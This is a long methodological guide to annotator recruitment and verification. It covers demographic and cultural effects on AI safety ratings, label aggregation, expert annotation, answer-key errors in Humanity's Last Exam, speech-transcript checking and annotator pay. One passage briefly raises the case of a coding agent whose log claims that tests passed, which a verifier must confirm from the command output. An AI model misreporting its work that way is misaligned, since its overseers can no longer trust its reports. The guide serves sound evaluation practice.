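Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each judge the same 350 chatbot conversations for *DICES Dataset*. They recruited across combinations of age and ethnicity and kept every individual rating. Most projects at the time used three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

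### Image safety: the DIVE dataset

The DIVE dataset applies this design to AI-generated images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender (two groups), age (three) and ethnicity (five), and kept 637 after excluding careless raters. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 images, shown with their prompts, for harm to themselves and to others.

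The researchers report each gap as the chance that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference:

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Ages 18–27 above ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These gaps are statistically significant but small, and the one for age is negligible. Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

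Small average differences between groups can change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, as a typical safety evaluation might. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the remaining raters passed. A team with few raters from these groups would probably have missed those images.

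*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the same 637 people, examined the two harm questions more closely, with harm scored from 0 to 4. For harm to self, the average was 1.09 among Black raters and 0.70 among White raters, a gap of 0.39. For harm to others, the gap was 0.19. The gap between women and men was also smaller for harm to others, at 0.08 compared with 0.21 for harm to self. Groups therefore differ less, and the makeup of the pool matters less, when a team asks "Would people find this harmful?" instead of "Do you find this harmful?"

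Wang and colleagues found that differences between groups of raters did not come only from pictures of their own group. When they removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images, the difference between women and men hardly changed. Removing the 200 images about race or nationality had just as little effect on the gap between White raters and the others. A team therefore also needs a varied pool of annotators for items that don't mention a group by name.

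### Country and culture

DIVE's image raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, studied what raters from a wider range of countries would add. They searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the demographics and the countries of their raters. They placed each rater on a world cultural map based on a long-running international survey of values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression.

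In six of the eight datasets, raters' cultural zone helped predict their ratings even after accounting for demographics. Some raters are consistently harsher than others, and adding cultural zone explained only about 5% of that variation on average.

The researchers then looked for items that one quarter of the map would probably consider unsafe but the others would consider safe. These made up 11% to 14% of items in four of the larger datasets. For example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quarter found an angry comment about the Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quarter did.

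The figure of roughly 10% is a loose estimate, because the researchers required only three raters from a quarter and counted an item if the split was more likely than not. Two votes out of three in one quarter and none out of three in another were enough. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%. At that rate, a culturally uniform pool might still wrongly pass about 300 of 10,000 items.

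### Does it help to recruit for lived experience?

Teams often use demographic categories as a proxy for experience. A team may recruit migrants to judge posts about immigration because it expects them to notice things others miss. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested that expectation in an experiment with 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom had direct experience of the topic they would judge. Each person rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, for 1,040 labels in all.

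Before rating any posts, some participants read a short story about a local dispute and discussed it with an AI interviewer. The AI then wrote up their experiences in the first person, and they could reread this text while they worked. The other participants rated the posts without these steps.

Recruiting for experience made no measurable difference to the harm ratings, although people with the experience found the posts more relevant to them. The interview raised the harm ratings, which averaged 3.12 on a five-point scale with it and 2.78 without it, a fairly small effect (a rank correlation of 0.25). Agreement fell from an already very low 0.11 to 0.07. On posts about gender, the average hardly changed, but the ratings spread out because the interview raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

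Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects labels when something reminds annotators of it. That is plausible, but with 52 people in each recruitment group, the study could have missed a modest effect of screening. Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the interview and rated accordingly. Because a model wrote the summaries, some may have rated in line with the model's account of their lives.

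The experiment suggests that a team recruiting people for their lived experience should give them time to think and a box to explain their answers. Prompting them to reflect can change the labels, so the team should give every group the same prompts and describe them in its published account.

All of these effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary material, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about, and Munir and colleagues wrote their posts so that people's backgrounds would matter.

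### The case against relying on demographics

Several groups have found that demographics predict an individual's answers poorly. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual labels in five tasks, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. They gave the model the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a code that identified the annotator.

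The code worked best because it let the model learn each annotator's habits. Demographics also seemed to help a little, but mostly for annotators with a combination of traits that nobody else shared, so the model was in effect using the traits to identify individuals. Demographics added almost nothing in tests on new annotators.

A person's values usually predict their ratings better than demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. Across several large datasets, past ratings predicted new ones best, these descriptions came second, and demographics were usually far behind. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative. When the researchers sorted the DICES raters into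 just two groups by their values, the grouping preserved 60% of the predictive information in the raters' past ratings.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot for harmfulness. Demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%.

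A more serious problem is that some published group differences may not exist. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and allowed for some people being harsher than others. The overall effects of race and age disappeared. The original analysis had adjusted for differences between comments but not between people, which can make a few unusually harsh people in a small group look like a group effect. Its 13,036 ratings came from only 262 people. If a fifth of the variation comes from each person's general harshness, those ratings provide about as much information on group differences as 1,200 independent ones.

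Demographics can still matter. Saakyan and colleagues also accounted for differences between individuals and still found that demographics improved predictions in six of their eight datasets. Maurer and colleagues found that some effects depended on the text. In POPQUORN, for instance, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In another dataset, the personal trait with the most consistent effect was how much someone cared about protecting vulnerable people, which is not a census category.

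### How both findings can be true

Groups can differ on average even when group membership predicts little about any one person. If each "unsafe" in the chatbot example counts as 1 and each "safe" as 0, the total variance in the even pool is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 within group A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within group B, which average 0.20. Only the remaining 0.04, a sixth of the total, is between the groups.

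Guessing "safe" for every annotator in this pool would be right 60% of the time, and guessing based on each annotator's group would raise that to 70%. That is a small gain from a 40-point gap, and real gaps are usually much smaller. If ratings follow bell curves and the two groups are equal in size, DIVE's largest gap, the 0.57 between Black and White raters, means that group membership explains about 1.5% of the variance in ratings. The 2.3% that Li and colleagues found is therefore roughly what we would expect if group differences are real but modest.

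Averages are easier to predict than individual answers because differences between people mostly cancel out. With 100 people from each group, the team would know group A's share to within about 8 percentage points and group B's to within about 10. It could be sure that the groups differed but still have little idea how the next person from group B would answer.

The best argument for demographic quotas is that a team can ask for someone's age before the work starts, but can only learn their rating habits after they have rated things. Saakyan and colleagues add that collecting each person's values is expensive on a large scale. Quotas can also be defended as fair, whether or not demographics predict ratings, because people who will live with a system's decisions have some claim to a say in them. The best argument against quotas is that a team may meet them and still recruit people who all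 think alike.

On balance, demographics are a reasonable way to decide whom to invite if the team also asks a few questions about relevant attitudes, but they are a bad basis for guessing answers that nobody gave.

### Decide whose judgment the label represents

The team first has to choose whose opinion the labels should represent. For the advice line's chatbot, that could be the callers, all the city's residents, or the people a careless reply would hurt most. The team should write down its choice before it sees any labels, or it will be tempted to pick whichever group gives the convenient answer.

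Sometimes labels should reflect a written policy rather than annotators' opinions. If a city forbids its chatbot from giving legal advice, annotators should apply that rule whether or not they agree with it. Training and clear examples then matter more than a varied pool of annotators, although people from different backgrounds can help write the policy.

### Set the quotas

Quotas should depend on that choice and on the material. Maurer and colleagues suggest, for example, that many women of different backgrounds should label items with slurs against women, while uncontroversial items need a less varied group of annotators.

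Grouping raters by a combination of traits can reveal differences that a single trait misses. In DIVE, raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another barely more than with everyone else, but Black raters of that age agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with raters outside their group. However, each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Adding four cultural regions to DIVE's 30 combinations would make 120, and having 20 people in each would mean recruiting 2,400.

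To identify an annotator's cultural background, Saakyan and colleagues recommend asking where the person has lived longest or was born. Current residence may reflect a recent move, and people with two nationalities may report whichever earns them more on the platform.

The quotas must also hold for each item, because a balanced pool can still produce unbalanced labels. In one hate-speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues noticed that posts full of slang and misspellings happened to have gone to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as harmless. A model trained on that data might learn to treat misspelled posts as safe.

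Language models did poorly in two studies at imitating annotators from a particular group, so they are not yet a reliable way to fill a missing quota. When Rastogi and colleagues told a model which group to imitate, its ratings correlated with that group's at about 0.23. Saakyan and colleagues had similar trouble with cultural regions. Both teams used small models, and stronger ones may do better, but a team would have to collect ratings from the group itself to find out.

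A model may be more useful for choosing which items need a wider pool of annotators. Saakyan and colleagues trained one to find culturally divisive items, and it scored 0.72 on a measure where flagging every item would score about 0.67. Because this improvement is small, a team using such a model should also send the wider pool a random sample of the items the model doesn't flag.

### Estimate how many raters each group needs

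The margin of error for a group's share of "unsafe" votes is at most about one divided by the square root of the number of raters in that group. The maximum is about 45 percentage points with five raters, 20 with 25, and 10 with 100. Five raters therefore tell us very little about their group's view of a single item.

The number also depends on the gap the team wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap on one item between 20% in one group and 60% in the other, the team needs about 20 raters per group. If the figures are 20% and 30%, it needs about 290 per group, which few projects can afford for every item.

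Small gaps therefore show up only across many items, where the number of people matters more than the number of ratings. DIVE has 20 to 30 or more ratings per image, which is enough to compare women with men on a single image. It has only about one rating per image from each of its 30 combinations, so comparing those requires the whole set. If the budget covers 1,000 ratings per group, the team will usually learn more about the groups from 50 people who rate 20 items each than from ten who rate 100 each.

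### Keep the individual labels

The team should store one row for each annotator and item, with a code for the annotator, the label, the time and any comment. Individual labels cannot be recovered from a file that contains only the majority label. For Pluralis, Parrish and colleagues publish a majority label for convenience and keep the individual labels alongside it.

Before combining labels, the team has to separate careless work from honest disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for signs such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These tests do not depend on anyone's opinion, whereas a filter that removes people for disagreeing with the majority could remove most of a small group.

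Annotators also sometimes answer the same item differently when they see it again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that neither demographics nor psychological traits predicted which raters would be inconsistent. A team cannot screen for inconsistency in advance, but it can measure it by repeating a few items later in the session. If an annotator changes one answer in five, some of the apparent disagreement between annotators is noise.

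### Decide how to combine them

The table applies four rules to the same chatbot reply. For the weighted rule, it assumes that 70% of the chatbot's users belong to group A.

| Rule | Pool with 80% group A | Even pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if most annotators say so | Safe (28%) | Safe (40%) |
| Unsafe if at least a third say so | Safe (28%) | Unsafe (40%) |
| The same, after weighting the groups to match the users | Safe (32%) | Safe (32%) |
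| Unsafe if most of any one group say so | Unsafe (60% of B) | Unsafe (60% of B) |

Weighting makes the expected result independent of who happened to sign up, and it suits a label that should represent all users. It works badly when a group has very few annotators. If group B had only two, each would determine 15% of the result.

The last rule protects minorities and makes sense when a mistake would hurt one group badly, but it can raise false alarms. If a team has 30 groups of five annotators, each drawn from a population where only 20% of people would call an item unsafe, there is an 83% chance that at least one group will have a majority for "unsafe". The rule therefore needs a few large groups that the team chose in advance.

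Some projects don't need a single verdict on each reply. A model can learn from all the annotators' votes, and a city reviewer can look at the replies that divide people. But if the chatbot must either send or block a reply, someone has to choose a rule for combining the votes and be able to defend it to the people it overrules.

### What it costs the annotators

Quotas require the team to collect personal details that can harm people if the data leaks. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and analysing annotators by such traits can make them human subjects, in which case the study needs an ethics review. The team should collect only the traits in its plan and let people decline to answer. Pei and Jurgens asked their demographic questions after the task, explained why they were asking, and allowed people to withhold any answer. More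 than 95% filled in the questionnaire. Asking afterwards also avoids reminding people of their identity just before they rate.

Annotators with a rare combination of traits can be identified even after their names are removed, and even the model that Orlikowski and colleagues trained could pick them out. Before releasing data, the team should count how many annotators share each combination and merge categories until no combination is rare. It can also replace exact ages with broad bands, or release group totals for each item and keep individual rows private.

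A quota can also lead a team to treat one person's opinion as the view of a whole group. In the chatbot example, 40% of group B think the reply is safe, so a team with only one annotator from group B has a 40% chance of recording the minority opinion as the group's view. Sorensen and colleagues warn that grouping people can erase their differences or lead to stereotypes. A team with only one or two people from a group should count their votes like anyone else's and make no claim about the group.

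The people a project most wants to hear from may also get the most distressing work. If every item needs as many ratings from group B as from group A, and the pool has 80 people from A and 20 from B, each person in B has to read four times as many items as each person in A. This is a heavy burden when the items are insults aimed at group B. Munir and colleagues report that several participants disclosed discrimination or religious hostility during the interviews, and they advise treating this emotional labour as a burden on workers. The team can recruit more people from the smaller group, cap how many such items anyone sees, and pay for the time spent on interviews and breaks.

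## Choosing annotators by expertise, and checking transcripts

Annotators from the right background may still lack the skills for the job. A verifier for the dialect recordings must know the dialect well, know something about the subjects callers raise, and be trained in the team's rules. People can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another, so the team should test each separately.

### Language, subject knowledge and training

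Understanding a language is a different skill from writing it. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, had ten native speakers correct machine transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali that few people read fluently. All nine who answered a survey had university degrees, but six had studied Bambara for less than three years. They struggled to match spoken sounds to a script they seldom use, a difficulty that a spoken interview in Bambara would not have revealed.

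Subject knowledge matters most when annotators have to judge whether a statement is true, and less when the instructions specify exactly what to look for. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* describes two medical tasks that general annotators did without medical training, because the rules relied on explicit patterns in the text. In the 2026 study, at least four of five annotators chose the same label for 80% of items in one task and 61% in the other.

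Poor instructions can cause disagreement that looks like a lack of expertise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students labelled the same political texts twice, the second time with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

Practice makes annotators faster but not necessarily more consistent. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people sped up as they labelled attempts at social influence. Agreement rose slightly among those with expert knowledge, from 0.38 to 0.41, and stayed at 0.29 among the others. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, reports that novices become more consistent with structured feedback and well-chosen examples.

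### Testing people before hiring them

| Skill | Test | Capable people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Correct a set of dialect clips | People who use another accepted spelling or have poor headphones |
| Subject | Qualification questions about terms that callers use | People who learned on the job and don't know the textbook term |
| Task | A trial batch, with feedback halfway through | Slow starters, and anyone who can't afford to do it unpaid |

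Short tests often give the wrong result. Suppose a good verifier gets 90% of clips right and a weak one gets 70%. With ten clips and a pass mark of nine, 26% of good verifiers fail and 15% of weak ones pass. With 40 clips and a pass mark of 33, 4% of good verifiers fail and 6% of weak ones pass. The longer test costs more, since the team should pay everyone who takes it.

Gold questions, which are items with known answers that a team mixes into ordinary work, are unreliable when the answer is a matter of interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) took theirs from items on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. New annotators failed 11.6% of these checks. But 7% to 13% of the original annotators (one or two of the 15) had also disagreed on each item, so many of the failures may have been honest differences of opinion. A team that dismissed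 people after one failure could lose many attentive workers.

A trial batch can show that an annotator reads the rules differently from the others, but not who is right. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 67% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30% and 25%. The new annotator may have misunderstood the rules, or the other two may have become used to overlooking mild cases. The team should go through some of the items with all three before deciding who is right.

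### What experts add

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared different groups' labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The simpler task was to pick the topics of a sentence, such as food or service, and the feeling about each. The harder task was to also mark the exact words. They then trained models on each group's labels and tested them against labels that two experts had agreed on. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the model scores are for one Llama model.

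| Annotators | Agreement, simple task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, simple task | Trained model, harder task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79 | 32 | 86 | 65 | £0.41 per sentence for three people |
| Students | 63 | 51 | 86 | 69 | Course credit |
| Language model | 97 | 90 | 85 | 66 | At most about $0.0025 per sentence |
| One expert | – | – | 86 | 71 | Several hours of revising existing labels |

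It hardly mattered who did the labelling for the simple task, but for the harder one the expert's labels produced a clearly better model than the crowdworkers' did. The comparison is biased towards the expert, however, who started from labels they had helped to prepare for an earlier version of the dataset.

Agreement was a poor guide to quality. The language model's labels were almost identical across five runs, but they were no better for training than the students' labels. The students' low score on the simple task came partly from two people who marked every topic a sentence did not mention as "neutral". Donhauser and colleagues added a warning about this for the crowdworkers. Adding the warning was much cheaper than hiring experts.

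Experts also disagree when the text is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence*, five political scientists labelled texts in their own fields. On texts that were easy for language models, pairs of experts and pairs of doctoral students both agreed 93% of the time, compared with 60% for crowdworkers. On texts where the models disagreed, agreement fell to 60% for both experts and students. There were only 20 texts per field, but the result suggests that careful non-experts can often replace specialists, and that when a text has two reasonable readings, improving the labelling rules helps more than hiring annotators with better credentials.

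High agreement among experts can also be misleading. *Counting on Consensus* points out that experts with similar training may agree because they share the same biases.

### An exam with faulty answers

Expertise does not guarantee a correct answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions for AI models. Subject experts wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them in two stages. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29%, give or take about 4 percentage points, had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

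According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The selection process made this worse because the organisers wanted questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong answer key looks hard when a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

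For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the entire exam. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The 73% they repaired or marked as uncertain did not necessarily all have wrong answers, because some repairs affected only the worked solution and some uncertain questions needed a specialist whom the team did not have. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer the team had corrected. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested, but rival companies' models gained about as much.

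For each repair, two expert teams worked independently and a third group chose or combined their versions. A simpler safeguard is to have question writers explain their answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required them to write out a full solution, although the scoring did not use it. Several found mistakes in their own questions while doing so. The dialect team can do the same for its qualification test by writing a note on why each answer is right and which other spellings are acceptable.

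### How to check a speech transcript

1. **Segmenting.** A program cuts the recording at pauses. The Bambara segments averaged 2.2 seconds, and transcribers found those over 15 seconds much harder. Very short clips have the opposite problem, because a verifier may need the previous sentence to recognise a name. The team should let verifiers play the neighbouring clips.
2. **Machine draft.** A speech recogniser transcribes each clip. The team saves an untouched copy so that it can later see what people changed.
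3. **Correction.** A verifier listens to the clip and edits the draft. A style guide covers dialect spellings, numbers, hesitations and people talking over one another. Verifiers mark unclear words instead of guessing.
4. **Second check.** Another person transcribes or corrects a sample of the clips without seeing the first verifier's version.
5. **Adjudication.** Where the two versions differ, a third person listens to the clip and chooses between them without knowing who wrote which. The adjudicator can also reject both or declare the word unintelligible. If the same disagreement keeps returning, the team changes the style guide.
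6. **Error measurement.** The team compares the machine drafts and the first verifiers' corrections with the adjudicated transcripts.

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

For example, if the caller says "please do not cut off my gas on Friday" and the draft reads "please do cut off my glass on Friday", the draft has one deletion and one substitution against the caller's nine words, so the WER is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%.

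Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally, so a transcript with two misspelled greetings gets the same score as one of the same length in which two wrong words reverse the caller's request. The team should therefore also count errors in names, numbers and negations separately. It should standardise spelling before calculating WER, or a difference between two accepted spellings of a dialect word will count as an error.

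### How to check a model's conversation or actions

If a coding agent's log ends with a claim that all tests passed, and the grading rule requires the agent to have run them, the verifier should find the command and its output rather than rely on the agent's summary. The steps are similar to those for checking speech transcripts.

The team first divides the rule into questions with clear answers, such as "Did the agent run the tests after its last change?" For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, six in-house annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each item in a sample of 150. The researchers fixed the sample before the audit, so they could not pick favourable items. They confirmed one faulty item (0.67%), but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be nearly 4%. The annotators assumed that the source facts were correct, so the audit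 did not check for factual errors.

A model can draft a verdict for each question and point to the relevant part of the log, but both the verdict and the reasons for it need checking. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, a separate model re-graded all 1,533 entries, and people then checked its objections against the source. Only seven reference replies were wrong, but nearly a fifth of the written reasons for the reference replies were also wrong. People also read 119 entries that the model had not flagged and found no faulty answers, which suggests that at most about 2.5% of the unflagged entries have faulty answers.

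Sometimes the best check is to repeat the work. *PaperAnchor* (2026) audited numbers that AI agents had written into research drafts. Recalculating the numbers caught 11 of 13 errors that a human had found, while a model acting as auditor caught two. Likewise, a verifier who can rerun a coding agent's tests will learn more than one who rereads the log.

Someone verifying a conversation often has to know its subject. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which human tutors supervised a model that drafted messages to pupils in UK classrooms. The tutors flagged five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. The count is a minimum because it includes only the errors that tutors noticed.

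Second checks and adjudication then work as they do for speech, but the team should not measure success by raw agreement. Suppose two verifiers each mark five of the same 100 agent logs as breaking the rule, but choose different logs. They agree on 90 logs but on no violations. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, is slightly below zero here.

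### When people accept a plausible draft

Verifiers who start from a draft may notice what is wrong with it but overlook what is missing. In *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), five trained annotators and an adjudicator spent about 350 hours checking interests that a model had inferred from people's social media posts. They removed 8% of the proposed tags, reworded 3% and added only 1%. The drafts may have been nearly complete, or people may find it easier to reject a tag than to think of a new one. Only a comparison with annotators who saw no draft could settle this.

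Schroeder and colleagues made such a comparison with 410 annotators, who sorted excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people per excerpt. Some worked unaided. Others saw a language model's suggestions as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The main test used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and the researchers repeated parts of it with a second model and with conversations from Boston.

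The suggestions did not save time. In New York, people spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. People given suggestions also had to rate them for helpfulness, which may explain the difference.

A majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when they couldn't see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when they could. With the suggestions, annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 19 excerpts instead of 4, so a health department reading the results could have drawn a different conclusion about why people get vaccinated. Seeing the suggestions also made annotators feel more confident.

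GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against the labels people made unaided and 0.79 against those they made with its suggestions, so the aided labels are unsuitable for testing GPT-4 itself. The suggestions did not necessarily make the labels worse, because the model may have pointed out themes that people had missed. The annotators were crowdworkers doing an interpretive task, and specialists might have resisted the suggestions more.

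Even expert annotators can be unreliable, however. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed three people with biomedical training pairs of medical answers, along with a short extract from the source. The answers in each pair differed by a small factual change, such as "with head injuries" and "without head injuries". The annotators' majority verdict scored 53%, barely better than guessing. The researchers later settled 73 disputed pairs using the full source documents, and confirmed that about 86% of the 120 altered answers were errors. The extracts had often been too short to show which answer was right.

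The evidence for speech is weaker. Everyone in the Bambara study started from a machine draft, so the study cannot show which errors they would have avoided by transcribing from scratch. Verifiers can replay the audio, which should limit these errors when the sound is clear. The risk is probably greatest when a call is noisy and the draft contains a fluent guess.

Having verifiers correct a recogniser's draft can also distort that recogniser's score. Suppose it gets 10% of words wrong and the verifiers correct four-fifths of those errors. The transcripts still contain the remaining errors, which make up 2% of words, so the recogniser appears to get only 8% wrong. An equally accurate recogniser that makes different mistakes would appear to get about 12% wrong, because its correct words are counted as errors wherever the transcript is wrong. The team therefore needs a test set transcribed by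 people who never saw the draft.

### Blind samples and planted errors

In a blind sample, second checkers transcribe some clips without a draft, or grade some logs without the model's verdict. They should not see the first person's notes either. In *PaperAnchor*, model auditors who could read notes on how each number had been produced reported 40 errors. When the researchers removed those notes and had the disputed items audited again, the second audit contradicted 17 of the 40.

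The team can estimate how many errors verifiers miss by planting some in the draft transcripts. If it plants 100 false words and the verifiers correct 85, they probably catch about 85% of similar errors, give or take 7 percentage points. If they also corrected 8,500 real errors, about 1,500 may remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the team should copy mistakes that the speech recogniser makes, including missing negations. It should also keep a list of the planted errors so that it can remove any that verifiers overlook.

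The test also needs correct drafts, because some checkers change answers that are already correct. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that had to support each draft answer with evidence or revise it. Given 58 correct drafts, it changed 19 and made 11 of them wrong. The researchers rejected the checker based on a pass mark they had set in advance.

### Is it fair to test workers secretly?

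A secret test shows how carefully people normally work. If verifiers know that some drafts contain planted errors, they may listen more carefully than usual, and the team will underestimate how many errors its earlier work contains. But with secret tests, workers can lose income because of a rule they did not know about and an answer key they cannot challenge.

The team can avoid most of this conflict by telling verifiers that some clips contain planted errors, without saying where they are. The contract might give the rate, such as about one clip in 50. If verifiers take more care as a result, that is welcome, since the aim is a good transcript. The team should pay for the time spent on these clips, show verifiers what they missed within a few days, and let them dispute the answer. It should never plant distressing material.

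A verifier who normally catches 85% of errors has an 18% chance of catching seven or fewer in a batch of ten, so one bad batch justifies more training but not dismissal. The team should consult its ethics board before publishing catch rates.

### Staffing the 50 hours

The plan below assumes that an hour of audio takes four hours to transcribe by correcting a draft and six hours without one. The team should replace both figures with its own after a pilot.

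| Role | People | Work | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 10 | Correct five hours of audio each | 20 hours |
| Second checker | 2 | Each transcribe the same two hours without a draft, then correct another hour and a half | 18 hours |
| Adjudicator | 1 | Decide about 350 disputed clips and maintain the style guide | 12 hours |

The two second checkers don't make first corrections, so they never check their own work. One comes from each country because the dialect may differ across the border. If they repeatedly disagree about the same word, both spellings may be correct. A single adjudicator who knows both varieties keeps the decisions consistent, and the team stores all versions in case someone later questions a decision.

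The two hours that both checkers transcribe become the test set, with 12 minutes taken from each verifier's share. The team keeps these calls out of the training data. The other three hours come from clips where a verifier marked a word as unclear or where a second speech recogniser produced a different draft. These clips are the most likely to contain errors, so the team should not use them to estimate the overall error rate.

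Checking and adjudication add 48 hours to the verifiers' 200. A second correction of all 50 hours of audio would add another 200. That would be worthwhile if a court were to rely on every transcript, but a recogniser can usually learn from training data with a few mistakes. Errors in the test set do more damage, because they affect every score the team reports.

Twelve minutes of speech contains roughly 1,800 words. That is enough to spot a verifier who leaves 6% of words wrong when the others leave 2%, but not enough to rank verifiers whose error rates differ by half a percentage point. The team might decide in advance that anyone with an error rate above 3% gets more training, and that a second checker then reviews the rest of that person's clips at the team's expense.

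## Working out the real hourly wage, and what pay does to quality

The staffing plan for the 50 hours of audio assumes that a verifier takes four hours to correct each hour. If it takes eight, a fixed fee pays half the hourly wage the team intended. The team therefore has to measure how long the work takes before it sets a price, including the time that clients often leave out.

### The wage formula

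Effective hourly wage = (pay for accepted work + bonuses − fees) ÷ (hours on accepted tasks + searching + training + waiting + rejected work)

Suppose a verifier earns $200 for 16 hours of accepted corrections, or $12.50 an hour. A $10 bonus, minus $6 in payment fees, brings the total to $204. But the verifier also spent two hours on unpaid training, two hours waiting for new clips, one hour looking for tasks and one hour on a batch that the team rejected. That makes 22 hours, so the effective wage is $9.27 an hour.

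The client can remove most of the unpaid hours by paying for training and having the next clips ready. It can't control how long people search for tasks on an open platform, but it can raise the rate to cover that time. If a worker spends two unpaid hours for every ten paid ones, the client has to pay $14.40 per paid hour for the effective wage to be $12 an hour.

### Timing a pilot

The people in the pilot should resemble the people who will do the job. A researcher who wrote the style guide will finish much sooner than someone reading it for the first time. The team should choose the clips at random, so that they include long and noisy ones, and start the clock when people open the instructions. It should also pay generously during the pilot, because it does not yet know what rate is fair. *I'm Not Mad* (2021), a study of how people interpret negated sentences, paid crowdworkers a high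 rate in its pilot for this reason.

Platform logs can give a misleading hourly wage. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, had records of when 2,676 workers accepted and submitted each task. Adding up the time from acceptance to submission counts some minutes twice, because 61% of the workers sometimes held several tasks at once. It also misses the gaps between tasks. The researchers instead grouped tasks less than a minute apart into sessions, and timed each session from the first acceptance to the last submission. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour by the first method and $1.99 by the second.

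A team can also use logged sessions and ask workers to note when they start and stop. If the log and the notes differ by more than about a fifth, the team should ask the worker why before choosing a figure. People usually speed up with practice, so a short pilot may overstate the time a long job will take. The simplest response is to keep the price unchanged and let workers earn more per hour as they get faster.

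### The Bambara timings

The Bambara project in Mali shows how wrong a guess about working time can be. Diarra and colleagues report that their ten transcribers, working at home, took 36 hours to correct one hour of audio. This figure assumes that everyone worked eight hours a day. Ten people working eight hours a day for 25 days makes 2,000 hours, and they finished 53.6 hours of audio, so the ratio is about 37.

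Even that is uncertain, because nobody measured the working day directly. The software recorded how long each person had the transcription page open, which averaged about nine hours a day and ranged from 5 to 15.1. Using those hours gives a ratio of about 42, but people may have left the page open during meals or Mali's frequent power cuts.

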